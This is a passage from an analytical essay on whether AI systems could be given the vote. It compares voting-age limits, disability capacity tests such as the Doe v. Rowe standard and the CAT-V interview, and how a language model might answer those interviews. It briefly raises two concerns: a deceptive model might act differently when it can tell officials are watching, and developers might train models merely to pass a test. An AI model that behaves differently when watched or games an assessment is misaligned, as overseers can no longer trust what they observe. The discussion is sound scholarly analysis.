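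The experts also forecast, at the median, that within five years of the first digital mind, such systems could together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion people. If both forecasts are right, a human majority would be refusing civil rights to a population whose interests might rival its own. That refusal would be hardest to defend if the only reason for it were that the population was not human.

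## The voting age as a precedent

The American statutes exclude a category without examining any of its members, as democracies have long done with young citizens. No official checks whether a seventeen-year-old understands elections before refusing her a ballot, so a legislator who wanted to exclude AI systems by category could claim to be following a rule that nearly everyone accepts.

### How an age limit works

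Legislators who want voters to have political capacity cannot easily observe it, so they use age as a proxy, which is easy to check and roughly tracks capacity. In October 2020, 205 of the 237 countries and territories with available data set the voting age for national elections at eighteen, and twelve set it lower.

As a proxy for political capacity, age errs in both directions. Where the voting age is eighteen, a sixteen-year-old who follows every budget cannot vote, while a forty-year-old who misunderstands how the governor is chosen can. Legislators seldom worry about the second kind of error. As the philosopher Nicholas Munn points out in *Capacity Testing as a Means for Increasing Political Inclusion*, democracies do not ask voters to justify their choices. A ballot counts the same whether the voter compared the parties carefully, obeyed a religious leader or chose at random.

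According to Cook, defenders of a voting age tend to admit that it wrongs capable minors. They think the wrong is justified because every alternative would be worse, so their case depends on how an age limit compares with a test.

### Why states prefer a birthday to a test

An age limit is easy to administer because the state already records births. An exam needs questions, examiners and a way to appeal. People might also have to retake it, since they can lose abilities as well as gain them.

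A test also gives power to whoever writes and marks it. Before the federal reforms of 1964 and 1965, officials in the American South used supposed tests of capacity to stop black citizens from voting. An age limit is harder to abuse in this way because officials cannot change when someone was born. Even an honest examiner would have to tell some citizens that they were unfit to take part, which could damage their self-respect. Officials who turn away a fifteen-year-old make no such judgment about her in particular, because they turn away everyone her age.

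The most important reason for accepting a voting age is that it treats people equally over their whole lives. A law that bars women from voting excludes them permanently, while a voting age excludes everyone for the same number of years. At any given moment it treats a child and her mother unequally, but the mother also had no vote as a child, and the child will have one as an adult.

The argument that children are excluded only temporarily is good but incomplete. A child who dies at fifteen never gets to vote. Someone in Britain who turns eighteen the day after a general election may wait about five years for the next, while a classmate two days older votes at once. López-Guerra rejects the argument altogether, because he thinks a temporary wrong is still a wrong. And although every child who lives long enough grows up, there are always children, and none of them votes on how schools are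 run.

### Three critics of the age limit

Nico Brando's *Is child disenfranchisement justified?* (2023) distinguishes between the principle used to justify excluding children from voting and the method used to decide whom to exclude. Brando finds most of the principles unsatisfactory, either because states apply them to children but not to other groups, or because they conflict with a commitment to equality. Financial dependence, for example, would have the first fault, since many students and some spouses are financially dependent and still vote. Brando thinks only political incompetence might be a valid ground. But this ground supports competence tests rather than an age threshold, and such tests may be difficult to carry out.

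Cook attacks the idea of political maturity, which age is supposed to stand for. Cook argues that reasonable people could reject any detailed account of the knowledge and moral ability that a mature voter needs. Maturity is also vague. Being a day younger never makes a mature person immature, but repeating that reasoning day by day would make a one-year-old politically mature.

Matthew Clayton, who defends the age limit, replies with a puzzle from the philosopher Warren Quinn. A man wears a device with a dial that runs from 0 to 1,000. Each notch adds too little pain to notice and earns him $10,000, so it always seems worth turning the dial once more, and he ends up rich and in agony. He would do better to choose a stopping point in advance. Clayton thinks legislators should do the same with the voting age, because lowering it by a day would never noticeably harm an election, but doing so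 thousands of times would. Cook answers that the man can compare definite amounts of money and pain, while nobody can measure maturity that way.

Cook's answer seems too strict. Legislators can know that seventeen-year-olds are usually more mature than seven-year-olds without having a unit of maturity, and any cutoff in a gradual process will look arbitrary when examined closely. Such a cutoff is tolerable because the people just below it will soon be above it.

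Cook would replace the age limit with a simple procedure. An applicant would go to a registration office, give her name, address and date of birth in a private session, and sign a statement accepting the rules of the ballot. She would then vote alone in a booth. This would test whether she can read and act for herself, but not her political views. Cook accepts that such a test is permissible only where everybody has had a fair chance to learn to read. He also accepts that it would protect only the most dependent children from parents who tried to control their votes.

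Cook wants children to vote partly because he thinks people learn to make political choices by making real ones, and he does not consider school councils or youth parliaments adequate substitutes. He argues that this would be safe by appealing to the Condorcet jury theorem, which applies to groups choosing between a right and a wrong answer. If voters decide independently and are on average more likely than not to be right, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. Cook argues that literate children would keep the average above chance because they can identify and express a preference.

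This does not follow. Being able to express a preference shows that a child is not choosing at random, but someone who does not choose at random can still be wrong more than half the time when choosing between two options. Suppose that 520 of 1,000 adults choose the better of two options, and that 100 children all choose the worse one because of the same misleading video. The worse option then wins by 580 votes to 520. Cook relies on work showing that mistaken voters do less damage when there are several options and their mistakes are spread among them, but that does not apply when they all make the same mistake.

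Munn keeps the age limit and adds a voluntary test for people below it. Everyone would get the vote automatically at a certain age, perhaps fourteen, though he thinks sixteen is more realistic politically. A younger citizen could qualify early by answering three questions. She would have to say how people will choose the next governor, say how the winner will be decided, and choose between two positions described to her. Each answer earns up to two points, and four points are enough, with nothing extra for a perfect score. As evidence that many children could pass, Munn cites a 1982 study by Olive Stevens, who claimed that nine-year-olds had the language to discuss politics and that eleven-year-olds had the vocabulary and framework to make a choice at a general election.

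Munn uses the design of his scheme to answer the usual objections to testing:

- Schools already test children, so one more short test would cost little.
- Nobody would have much reason to corrupt it, because a child who passed would gain only a few years of voting, and no one could lose a vote by failing.
- It would not exclude anyone permanently, because people who failed would still qualify by age.
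- Wealthy or religious schools might coach their pupils, but he thinks it does not matter how someone became capable.

For human beings, Munn's proposal is the most attractive of the three. It corrects the clearest wrong that an age limit does without giving anybody a new power to disenfranchise. It would probably favour children whose parents talk about politics at home, but only until their classmates reached voting age. Most of his replies to objections depend on everyone getting the vote at a set age, whether or not they pass the test, and would be much weaker without that guarantee.

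### Evidence on sixteen-year-old voters

In 2007 Austria became the first country in the European Union to let sixteen-year-olds vote in national elections, so researchers could study people under eighteen who had the right to vote. In *Voting at 16*, Markus Wagner, David Johann and Sylvia Kritzinger (2012) used survey data from around the 2009 European Parliament election and found that sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds chose parties that matched their own political views about as well as older voters did. The younger group was less likely to vote, but a lack of ability or motivation did not explain this.

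Matching votes to views is a sensible measure because researchers do not have to decide which party deserved to win. But because it avoids that judgment, it shows only whether voters are consistent, and Brennan also wants them to be well informed and reasonable. The study covers only one country and an election in which most people see less at stake than in a national one.

Evidence from Norway, which let sixteen-year-olds vote in some municipalities in the 2011 local elections, is less favourable. Johannes Bergh (2013), in *Does voting rights affect the political maturity of 16- and 17-year-olds?*, found that they were less politically mature than eighteen-year-olds and that having the vote did not change this. This is evidence against the hope that people quickly develop the capacity to vote once they have the right. It does less to undermine the Austrian finding, since someone less interested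 in politics can still choose the party closest to her views.

Scotland lowered its voting age to sixteen for the 2014 independence referendum. In newer work, Jan Eichhorn and Christine Huebner found that people there who could first vote at sixteen or seventeen were still voting at higher rates in their early twenties than people who had to wait until eighteen. This supports López-Guerra's suggestion that early voting forms a habit, though it does not show that the votes were better.

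Grace Icenogle and colleagues (2019), in *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity*, tested the reasoning and self-control of 5,227 people aged ten to thirty in eleven countries. On average, the ability to reason without time pressure reached adult levels at around sixteen, but self-control, including the ability to resist impulses, did not do so until after eighteen. Voting mostly requires the first ability, since voters have weeks to decide and mark their ballots alone. The results therefore support a lower age for voting than for activities that require restraint in the moment. However, campaigns stir up strong feelings, and some voters of every age decide on impulse. The averages also don't show how much people of the same age differ.

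### Where people can vote at sixteen

Austria, Malta, Brazil and Cuba have a voting age of sixteen for all elections. Germany uses it for European Parliament elections and some state and local ones, but its national voting age is still eighteen because lowering it would require a change to the constitution. Scotland and Wales use sixteen for elections to their own parliaments and councils, and a few American towns use it for local elections. In New Zealand, the Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that a voting age of eighteen was inconsistent with the right to be free from age discrimination, but in 2024 a new government withdrew the bill to lower it.

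In 2026 Estonia's parliament voted 59 to 28 to let sixteen-year-olds vote in European Parliament elections from 2029 (ERR News, *Estonian parliament supports lower voting age at European Parliament elections*). Sixteen-year-olds have been able to vote in the country's local elections since 2017. Before the 2026 vote, a parliamentary committee commissioned the University of Tartu to study young people's decision-making capacity. Few legislatures had studied this when they set the voting age at eighteen.

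The United Kingdom's voting age for elections to the House of Commons is still eighteen. The Representation of the People Bill would lower it to sixteen, which would add about 1.7 million voters. MPs passed the bill in early September 2026. On 24 November it was still in committee in the House of Lords, according to BOVF's *Overseas voting debated in the House of Lords* (2026), an account by a group that represents British voters abroad.

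The Lords have had difficulty explaining why the voting age should be sixteen. Baroness Coffey and Baroness Fox proposed seventeen instead to find out why the government had chosen sixteen, according to the list of amendments in UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026). Llewelyn reports in *UK Government accused of gerrymandering over plans to lower voting age* that the minister answered that sixteen is the right age and would match Scotland and Wales. Neither reason is about capacity. The minimum age for candidates would stay at eighteen, and Lord Udny-Lister called the bill flawed for letting people vote who could not stand for election. He also proposed a referendum on lowering the voting age, but his amendment left ministers to decide who could vote in it, including whether sixteen-year-olds could.

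### Why the precedent does not carry over to AI

An age limit works for people because they develop at roughly similar rates. The eleven countries that Icenogle and her colleagues studied differ greatly in schooling and wealth, but abilities matured in much the same general order across them. A legislature can therefore expect what it learns about this year's sixteen-year-olds to be true of next year's.

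Unlike children, AI systems do not develop along a common path as they age. A language model stays as it was at release unless its developer changes it. Age would even be a misleading criterion, because older models are usually less capable than newer ones. A rule that admitted models after five years would give votes to obsolete systems and withhold them from their better successors. And since versions differ so much, what officials learned about one might not be true of the next.

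A child becomes eligible to vote on her eighteenth birthday without anyone having to decide that she deserves it, but an AI system that the law excludes as a category stays excluded until a legislature changes the law. The best defence of the voting age is that it treats people equally over a whole life. That defence cannot justify excluding AI systems permanently, because no later stage of their existence would make up for the earlier exclusion.

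Refusing the vote to a capable seventeen-year-old is tolerable because she will soon be eighteen. That reason doesn't apply to Emma, the emulated human mind, so a legislator can't justify excluding her by citing the voting age. Excluding the morally intelligent machine needs no such justification because the machine has no interests.

The precedent also does little to help people who want to include AI systems. A state that lowers its voting age because sixteen-year-olds can reason well enough does not have to admit any machine that reasons as well as they do. Sixteen-year-olds are already citizens, and nobody doubts that their interests count, so evidence that they reason well enough removes the one reason for making them wait. Supporters of a machine that reasons equally well would still have to show that it has a claim to be a member.

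### What could replace age

If a legislature wanted to admit some AI systems, it would need a rule that, like the voting age, determined eligibility without testing each individual. It could certify a version of a model, much as regulators approve cars by testing one example of a design and then allowing the manufacturer to sell the rest. Certification would be much cheaper than testing every copy, and it would treat all copies of a version alike.

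However, two copies of the same version of an AI system can behave very differently, because the companies that use them give them different instructions, information and access to other software. A certificate would have to cover these too, so almost every company would need its own. Developers also update their models. If every update cancelled the certificate, a developer could decide when its systems lost their votes. If no update did, the certificate would soon describe a system that no longer existed.

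Certification would also give officials far more power than a voting age does. Conservative peers accused the Labour government of lowering the voting age to gain votes, and the minister replied that the peers were also predicting gains for smaller parties. Nobody can be sure how 1.7 million teenagers will vote, but a minister deciding whether to certify a model could first ask it which party it preferred. That one decision would admit or exclude every copy of the model.

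Munn's replies to the objections against testing do not work for a test of AI systems. A developer would have a strong reason to corrupt the test, because it would gain a permanent block of votes. Coaching would also be a bigger problem, because a coached child keeps what she has learned about elections, whereas a developer can train a model merely to pass. And a child who fails still gets the vote on reaching the voting age, but a model version that failed would not.

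Cook's registration form would also have to change. A language model could fill in every box, but it has no home address, and its date of birth could be the day its training ended, the day it was released or the day a user started a particular copy. The form is a reasonable test for children partly because each applicant is one person who lives in one place, which also lets officials prevent anyone from registering twice.

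Another substitute is a probationary period. A system would operate for a fixed time, perhaps five years, and then receive the vote unless officials had found that it lacked political capacity. The closest human parallel is naturalisation, since many countries require immigrants to complete some years of residence before becoming citizens. Like the voting age, probation would give the exclusion an end date, which is the main justification for the voting age.

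A developer might replace a system long before its probation ended. Shortening the period would leave officials with little evidence, and letting a new version inherit its predecessor's record would credit it with the behaviour of a different system. Observation may also be unreliable if a system can tell that officials are watching, which is Rost's worry about deceptive models. Officials could ask it to cast practice votes, but these would show only how it votes when the result has no effect.

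A fixed date would also add to the problem of copying. A state knows roughly how many of its citizens will turn eighteen in ten years, but it could not know how many copies of a model would be running on the day its probation ended.

A more modest step would be to put the time limit on the law rather than on the AI systems. A statute excluding them could expire every five years unless legislators renewed it, and legislators could commission new research first, as the Estonian committee did. They would then have to justify the exclusion again as the technology changed. But they could keep renewing it indefinitely, so no system would be guaranteed a vote.

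## Disability and individual voting tests as precedents

An age limit makes it unnecessary to test each person's capacity to vote. Adults with cognitive impairments or mental illnesses have often been denied the vote without being tested. In many countries, a judge who appoints a guardian to make decisions for someone also ends that person's right to vote, sometimes without asking whether they could use it. When courts began to object to this practice, they had to decide what a voter must be able to do. Researchers then turned one court's answer into a test, which is the closest thing modern democracies have to an examination of political capacity.

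### Doe v. Rowe

From 1965, Maine's constitution denied the vote to people under guardianship because of mental illness. The earlier text had excluded paupers and everyone under guardianship, so the change was a liberal reform in its time. Voters rejected repeal by large margins in 1997 and 2000, according to the *Doe Decision* (Maine Attorney General's Office, 2001).

In *Doe v. Rowe* (2001), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine, three women under guardianship sued the state under the names Jane, Jill and June Doe. Jane and Jill, who both had bipolar disorder, asked their local probate courts to restore their right to vote in time for the November 2000 election. Nobody opposed either request, but the outcome depended on which judge heard it. Jane's judge granted hers, while Jill's judge, in another county, refused and cited the state constitution. Jill's psychiatrist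 thought she could not make responsible decisions about her own treatment but was quite able to vote. June had earned a high school diploma while under guardianship. When her psychiatrist went through the ballot with her, she wanted to leave some questions blank because she did not know enough about them.

The court found that Maine had denied the women due process because nobody had warned them that they would lose the vote under guardianship or given them a chance to object. It also found that the state had denied them equal protection, since for twenty years officials had applied the bar only to people with psychiatric diagnoses. People under guardianship because of an intellectual disability or senility could vote whether or not they understood elections. The rule therefore excluded people who had the capacity to vote and admitted people who lacked it.

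The court replaced the bar with a narrow standard. Someone is incompetent to vote only if she cannot understand the nature and effect of voting well enough to make an individual choice. Roughly, she must know that people choose officials by casting ballots and that the count decides who takes office, and she must be able to pick a candidate. She doesn't need to know what the candidates propose or have good reasons for her choice. This standard is much lower than the threshold in Christiano's theory.

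The parties proposed this standard themselves. They also agreed, for the purposes of the case, that Maine had a compelling interest in making sure that voters could understand voting. The court therefore did not have to decide whether a state may require any capacity at all, only whether Maine's rule served that interest. Nobody appealed, so no higher court considered whether a state may require capacity.

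### A six-question interview

A psychiatrist, a law professor and a physician, Appelbaum, Bonnie and Karlawish (2005), in *The Capacity to Vote of Persons With Alzheimer's Disease*, turned the standard into a short interview, the Competence Assessment Tool for Voting. The interviewer asks the person to imagine that it is the day of an election for governor, and then puts six questions to her:

- How will people choose the next governor?
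- How will it be decided who has won?
- Which of two candidates, whose positions the interviewer reads aloud and hands over in writing, would she vote for?
- How is her candidate better than the other one?
- How could that candidate's victory affect her own life?
- Would she want to vote in the next election for governor, and why?

Each answer earns two points if it is adequate, one if it is marginal and none if it is clearly inadequate. On the second question, the answer that officials will count the votes and the person with the most will win gets two points, "By the numbers" gets one, and an answer about the candidates' star signs gets none. The first three questions cover the court's standard and are scored out of six. Munn's proposed test for children covers almost exactly the same things. The other three questions, on reasoning and on appreciating what voting means, go beyond the standard,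 and Appelbaum and his colleagues included them only for comparison.

Researchers interviewed 33 people with Alzheimer's disease, whose average age was nearly 78, at a memory clinic at the University of Pennsylvania. They graded the severity of each patient's dementia with the Mini-Mental State Examination, a common screening test of memory, attention and language with a maximum score of 30.

| Severity of dementia | Mini-Mental score | Patients | Score on the court's standard (out of 6) |
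|---|---|---|---|
| Very mild | above 23 | 5 | all scored 6 |
| Mild | 20 to 23 | 8 | most scored 6 |
| Moderate | 12 to 19 | 11 | from 2 to 6 |
| Severe | below 12 | 9 | all scored 2 or less |

The diagnosis therefore predicted very little for people in the middle, which is the best argument for testing individuals. The three questions took less than four minutes on average, and two raters who scored the interviews separately agreed closely.

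The patients found choosing a candidate much easier than understanding voting. Of the 33 patients, 29 could pick a candidate, which earned them two points even if they did not know what an election was. Only one patient understood voting perfectly but failed to choose, because they were undecided. Appelbaum and his colleagues concede that indecision ought to count as a choice.

Patients' desire to vote was a poor guide to their capacity to vote. Eight of the 14 patients who scored four or less wanted to vote, including two of the three who scored zero. Some people suggest avoiding tests by giving a ballot to anyone who asks for one, but these results show that this would give ballots to some people with very low scores. The results also complicate López-Guerra's idea of franchise capacity, since a person may sincerely want to vote without understanding what voting is.

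The researchers did not set a pass mark. A score of six is clearly enough and a zero clearly isn't, but the data don't show how to treat a three. They advise treating people with moderate dementia as eligible unless there is a clear sign of incapacity. They also advise against using the reasoning questions to exclude anyone, because they would disqualify people who understand elections, and because asking voters for their reasons recalls the old literacy tests of the American South.

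### Later studies with the same questions

The interview has produced quite different results in different groups. Raad, Karlawish and Appelbaum (2009), in *The Capacity to Vote of Persons With Serious Mental Illness*, gave it to 52 patients at two New York clinics, most of whom had psychotic disorders. On the court's standard, 92 per cent scored five or six, and the severity of their symptoms made no measurable difference. The patients also filled in a sample ballot, and only one marked the wrong candidate. Eight others marked the right one with a tick instead of the required cross.

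People in hospital did worse. In an Israeli study by Doron and colleagues, summarised in *An assessment of voting knowledge and related decisions*, 41 per cent of the 56 psychiatric inpatients interviewed fell into the low-capacity group. Patients well enough to live at home may be more capable, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because the Israeli researchers used all six questions and grouped people statistically.

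Work on dementia has mostly confirmed the first results. In *Capacity to Vote in Persons with Dementia and the Elderly* (2011), Irastorza, Corujo and Bañuelos tested 68 people with dementia and 25 without in Spain, and also found that scores rose with general cognitive ability. People with mild dementia usually kept the capacity to vote, while those with moderate dementia varied widely.

Poptsi, Moraitou and colleagues (2022) reached a far harsher conclusion in the largest study, *Examining Voting Capacity in Older Adults with and without Cognitive Decline*. They interviewed 391 older people in Greece and, for each question, calculated the Mini-Mental score that best separated people who answered adequately from those who did not. The score was 19.5 for the question about how people choose a government and 27.5 for the question about how the result could affect one's life. They concluded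 that only people who score above 28 have full voting capacity, and that people with Alzheimer's disease have cast votes that should not have counted.

This does not follow from their data. The cut-offs only predict who will answer well, so if a woman scores 21 on the Mini-Mental but answers every question correctly, the prediction was wrong in her case. The conclusion also makes all six questions compulsory, including those that the interview's designers thought nobody should use to exclude a voter. On the first question, 85 per cent of the whole sample answered adequately, although well over a third had dementia. Each added question moves the test from a minimum that almost everyone can meet towards a standard that many ordinary voters might miss, which is the drift Dahl feared. Raad and his colleagues suggest finding out how people without any illness score before setting a pass mark,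 so that patients do not have to meet a higher standard than everybody else.

Judges have rarely used any such instrument. A thesis by Cioanca (2020) finds that courts assess capacity without standardised criteria, which exposes people with disabilities to discrimination. Political theorist Alexandru Volacu's Justice Everywhere essay, *Are Persons with Intellectual Disabilities Unjustly Disenfranchised?*, quotes someone who lost the vote after a judge asked about day-to-day politics at a time when they had not been following the news. Many voters could not have answered the judge's questions either, but they keep the vote without being questioned.

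### The European court and the UN committee

In *Alajos Kiss v. Hungary* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights ruled on the case of a man with manic depression whom Hungary had removed from the electoral register because he was under partial guardianship. The court accepted that a state may try to ensure that only people capable of making conscious and judicious decisions take part in public affairs. But it held that Hungary could not pursue this aim by excluding everyone under guardianship without a judge considering each person's case.

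Hungary changed its law in 2012 so that judges would decide whether each person with limited mental capacity could vote. That met the court's demand but did not satisfy the committee that monitors the 2006 United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. Article 12 of the convention guarantees everyone equal recognition before the law, and Article 29 guarantees people with disabilities the right to vote on an equal basis with others. In *Bujdosó v. Hungary* (2013), six people with intellectual disabilities complained that they had been unable to vote in the 2010 elections. Hungary pointed to its new law. The committee replied that Article 29 allows no exception for any group of people with disabilities, and that taking away someone's vote because of a disability is discrimination even when a judge has assessed that person individually.

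The committee bases its position on a distinction between legal capacity, which is the ability to hold and exercise rights, and mental capacity, which is a person's skill at making decisions and varies between people and situations. It holds that a state may not take away a person's legal capacity because she has less mental capacity, and must instead help her use her rights. This was a large change. Anderson (2012) notes in *Intellectual Disability and the Human Right to Vote* that lawyers had usually treated the right to vote as a qualified right, which allowed states to exclude children, prisoners, non-citizens and people who lacked mental capacity.

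The European court has not followed the committee. In *Caamaño Valle v. Spain* (2021), a mother challenged Spanish courts' decision to take away her daughter's vote. The courts had assessed the daughter individually and found that she was easily influenced and unaware of what her vote would do, and the European court saw no violation. It also ruled for Denmark that year in *Strøbye and Rosenlind*. In 2022 it ruled against Bulgaria, which had removed a man's vote merely because he was under partial guardianship. In these cases, the court has allowed states to exclude people from voting only after an individual assessment.

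The committee has the better argument about discrimination. Only people with disabilities have to undergo these assessments, while other citizens can vote no matter how little they know. If a state put the same three questions to every voter, discrimination would be harder to prove, though most of those who failed would probably still have a disability. The committee has a weaker answer to the worry behind the Spanish decision, which is that a person who doesn't know what a ballot is for may cast a vote that someone else has chosen.

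### Where the law stands

The trend among EU member states is towards the committee's position. At the end of 2023, 14 states let everyone under guardianship vote, up from 10 in 2014, according to the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). Seven still excluded people under guardianship automatically, down from 13, while the number that restricted voting case by case rose from four to six.

The seven were Bulgaria, Cyprus, Estonia, Greece, Malta, Poland and Romania, but in some of them the law was less strict than their inclusion suggests. Estonia's Supreme Court had already decided that people deprived of legal capacity do not automatically lose the capacity to vote. Romania's Constitutional Court had struck down the guardianship system on which the exclusion depended. A Polish district court had held in 2019 that a blanket ban in European elections broke EU law. In 2022 the European Parliament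 proposed that every EU citizen aged sixteen or over be able to vote in European elections regardless of legal capacity, but this had not become law when FRA reported.

The more telling changes are in countries that already decided case by case. In France, a guardianship judge could suspend a person's vote until Parliament removed that power in 2019. Spain gave the vote to people with intellectual disabilities in 2018, so it had already abandoned the exclusion when the European court upheld it. Slovenia's courts used to apply a test much like Maine's. According to FRA's *Can persons deprived of legal capacity vote?*, the test was whether the person could understand the meaning, purpose and effect of elections. Slovenia's Supreme Court defended such restrictions in 2022, but in 2024 the legislature took away the courts' power to impose them.

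The United States has changed less. *A New Approach to Disability, "Mental Incapacity," and the Right to Vote*, a law review article, reports that the vast majority of states have laws that disenfranchise people who lack mental capacity. The rules differ widely. Raad and his colleagues noted in 2009 that some state constitutions still denied the vote to any "idiot" or "insane person" without defining the terms. New Jersey's voters amended such a provision. Missouri defended its own, which a federal appeals court upheld only because it read the rule as requiring an individual assessment. *Doe v. Rowe* has mainly been a model for limiting exclusions, and many states have never adopted its standard.

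Few countries yet share the committee's view. Volacu cites a 2016 study that found that only 11 per cent of the 193 UN member states had enfranchised everyone with an intellectual disability.

### Supported voting

If states may not exclude anyone for incapacity, they need another way to deal with voters who cannot manage alone, and the convention calls for supporting them. A helper may drive someone to the polling station, explain the ballot in simpler words, or mark the name the voter has chosen. Slovenia's new law lets voters with intellectual disabilities bring a person of their choice to the polling station. In each case the voter decides and the helper carries out the decision, unlike in the guardian voting that Nussbaum proposes.

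Attila Mráz examines the hardest case for this approach, an adult who has never been able to tell anyone what she wants. The committee advises helpers to rely on the best interpretation of such a person's will and preferences. Mráz objects that will and preferences are different. A carer can learn from years of observation that a woman loves parks and dislikes loud politicians. But voting also requires her to decide what to do about her preferences, and she might prefer parks yet vote to fund a community centre because poorer neighbours need it more. Nobody can know that decision unless she communicates it.

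Mráz nonetheless thinks the law should presume that every adult has the capacity to judge, whether or not she has it. If she cannot express a choice, respecting her judgment may then seem to require leaving her ballot blank. The same approach would be cruel in medicine, where somebody has to consent to treatment for a patient who cannot speak, but an unused ballot does not put her life at risk. Mráz also denies that a surrogate's vote would make her the political equal of others, because the surrogate would still hold the power.

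He finds some justification for surrogate voting in the ethics of care, which starts from people's dependence on one another. A carer who votes according to a woman's preferences may be caring for her politically, and the law may allow this in special circumstances. But the carer could also think of her when casting his own ballot, or lobby for better services, so there is no duty to provide a surrogate vote. Other writers are more open to surrogate voting. Volacu describes a proposal by Kasim Khorasanee and Matilda Carter in which an independent professional would work with the disabled person to find out her interests and preferences, then cast the vote so that her guardian would not control it.

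Mráz's view seems right for someone who has never communicated, but the presumption of capacity is an odd way to support it. If she has no political judgment, leaving her ballot blank does not protect anything of hers, while a careful surrogate's vote might do her some good. The presumption is easier to defend as a rule for officials, who are likely to underestimate people they cannot understand.

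### Mráz's puzzle

The convention makes it harder to ignore an old inconsistency between how voting rules treat children and how they treat adults with cognitive disabilities. In his dissertation, Mráz gives the example of Amy, who is five, and Chris, who is 37 and has most of the cognitive skills of an eleven-year-old. Both have favourite politicians and ideas about what would make life better for their families. If Chris may vote, it is not obvious why an ordinary eleven-year-old may not.

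Mráz later turned this into a puzzle about three claims:

- People have the right to vote because they are political equals.
- Children may not vote because they lack capacity.
- Every adult may vote.

He argues that a theory of the franchise can adequately accommodate at most two of them. If equality gives a vote to everyone who lives under the laws, and adults keep it whatever their abilities, then lack of capacity can't be what disqualifies children. If lack of capacity disqualifies children, it should disqualify Chris too. Someone who excludes the eleven-year-old but includes Chris seems to have given up treating them as equals, since they have the same abilities.

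His solution uses two principles. Political equality requires a vote for every adult, regardless of cognitive capacity, but permits a state to exclude children. Collective competence requires their exclusion, because an electorate that included every child would fall short of the modest level of competence it demands of the electorate as a body. This second principle does not rank or test individual voters, and it gives no reason to exclude adults with cognitive disabilities, since the electorate still meets the required level when they are included.

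The difference depends partly on numbers. Volacu credits Mráz with the point that people with intellectual disabilities are too small a share of the electorate to lower its quality, and French figures fit this. According to FRA, about 300,000 adults under guardianship regained the vote, and about 3,000 of them voted in the next European elections. Volacu adds that countries that exclude nobody on this ground, such as Sweden, do no worse than countries that exclude some people, such as Bulgaria. The comparison is weak evidence because Sweden and Bulgaria differ in too many other ways.

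The size of a group is an awkward basis for its right to vote. Wall estimates that around a tenth of adults have dementia or severe cognitive impairment. Many of them would pass the Maine questions, but the share of adults who would fail could grow as a society ages, and the principle might then justify excluding them. The result also depends on how people are grouped. Five-year-olds are only about one per cent of a typical population, so admitting Amy's age group alone would do no more damage than admitting everyone like Chris. A defender can answer that a state couldn't admit five-year-olds and refuse six-year-olds, but it isn't clear why eleven-year-olds should be grouped with infants rather than with adults who think as they do.

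Mráz's solution avoids the worst of his own objection to Brennan, about the step from a group to its members, because political equality has already permitted the exclusion of children, so nobody loses a vote that equality demands. But the solution then depends mostly on equality, and it needs an explanation of why equality treats children and adults differently. The best explanation is probably the one that defenders of the voting age give, that a child's exclusion ends and Chris's would not. That explains the difference without counting anyone, but it makes the exclusion of children depend as much on its being temporary as on their capacity.

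Mráz was less sure in 2016, when he concluded that political equality gives reasons both for and against including people below a minimum capacity. His later view is more useful to lawmakers because it justifies what many of them are already doing.

### What a test for AI systems could borrow

The Maine standard differs from an examination for admitting AI systems, though a legislature might cite it as evidence that democracies already test political capacity. Nobody doubted that Jill Doe was a member of the democracy, just as nobody doubts that a sixteen-year-old is. The question in her case was whether the state could take away a vote she would otherwise have had, whereas a test for AI systems would have to give them one.

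General practice in democracies doesn't support testing AI systems for political capacity either. No democracy examines adults before letting them vote, and most countries that exclude adults for incapacity still do so largely by category. Where individual assessment exists, it was often introduced as a safeguard against automatic exclusion, and France, Spain and Slovenia have since abandoned it for their own citizens. The European court still permits states to exclude a citizen after an individual assessment, but that is not a precedent for admitting anyone who passes one, including an AI system.

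The trend away from testing citizens does not show that testing an AI system would be wrong. Some of the reasons against testing citizens, such as the insult to those who fail, do not apply to a system that has no feelings. Mistakes would also have different consequences, since failing a capable citizen takes away her vote, while passing an unsuitable model would give its developer a block of votes. Doubt about capacity, which is a reason to let a citizen vote, would therefore have to be a reason to exclude an AI system.

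## Whether current AI systems can form and express political judgments

Published studies of the Maine interview and other tests of voting capacity all appear to concern people, not language models. But the questions are short and public, so we can estimate fairly well how a current model would do. Researchers have also measured several related abilities in models, including forecasting, persuasion and keeping to a political position.

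### The six questions put to a language model

The first two questions, on how people will choose the next governor and how the winner will be decided, are easy for a language model because they require only having read a lot about elections. According to the scoring guide, *Competence Assessment Tool for Voting (CAT-V)*, it is enough to say that people will vote and that the candidate with more votes will win. A model would almost certainly get all four points, and could add that some states hold a run-off.

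For the third question, the interviewer describes two candidates. One would spend more on health insurance and schools and is willing to raise taxes, while the other opposes all of this. If the person wavers, the interviewer presses for an answer, and anyone who still doesn't choose a candidate gets no points.

Models differ most on this question. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave nine leading models the official information on 48 Swiss referendums held between 2021 and 2026 and told them to answer only yes or no. In the main German-language version, six models voted on every referendum and two others missed one or two. The ninth, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused 98 per cent of the time. If it did the same in the interview, it would score four out of six on the court's standard. The interview's designers say that four might be enough, depending on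 whether a voter must be able to choose.

The fourth question is why the chosen candidate is better than the other. Naming one difference earns full marks, and "I just think he's good" earns nothing. A model could name many differences, but the interviewer cannot check whether any of them led to the choice. The interviewer cannot check this for people either, and the court's standard does not require voters to give reasons.

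The fifth question is how the candidate's victory could affect the person's own life. In *The Capacity to Vote of Persons With Serious Mental Illness*, 77 per cent of the patients got full marks on this question, compared with at least 90 per cent on each of the first three. A model could predict what the victory would mean for a nurse with two children, but it pays no taxes and needs no health insurance. However, the guide also gives full marks to people who expect no effect and have a coherent reason, such as that they are about to move to another state or expect to die within a year. A model would also be giving a coherent reason if it said that it was a computer program with no life to affect.

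The sixth question is whether the person would want to vote in the next election, and why. "I don't care who wins" gets two points, because it reflects a real feature of voting. "They might not let me" gets one. A model that said no because the law does not let AI systems vote would give almost the one-point answer, though in its case that answer would be correct. A model that said yes because its vote would make its candidate more likely to win would repeat the guide's example of a perfect answer, so the interviewer could not tell whether the model wanted anything.

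A fluent system can therefore pass the first four questions by producing text, if it will name a candidate. The last two were written for people whose lives an election could change, but a model could still get full marks on them because the designers did not expect to interview anyone else.

In the *Voting Simulation*, the interviewer tells the New York patients which candidate to mark on a sample ballot, so the task tests whether a person can express a choice but not whether they can form a political judgment. An AI system that can operate a web browser could do the same on a screen, and Mráz's well-trained chimpanzees could perhaps do it on paper.

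### What a pass would mean

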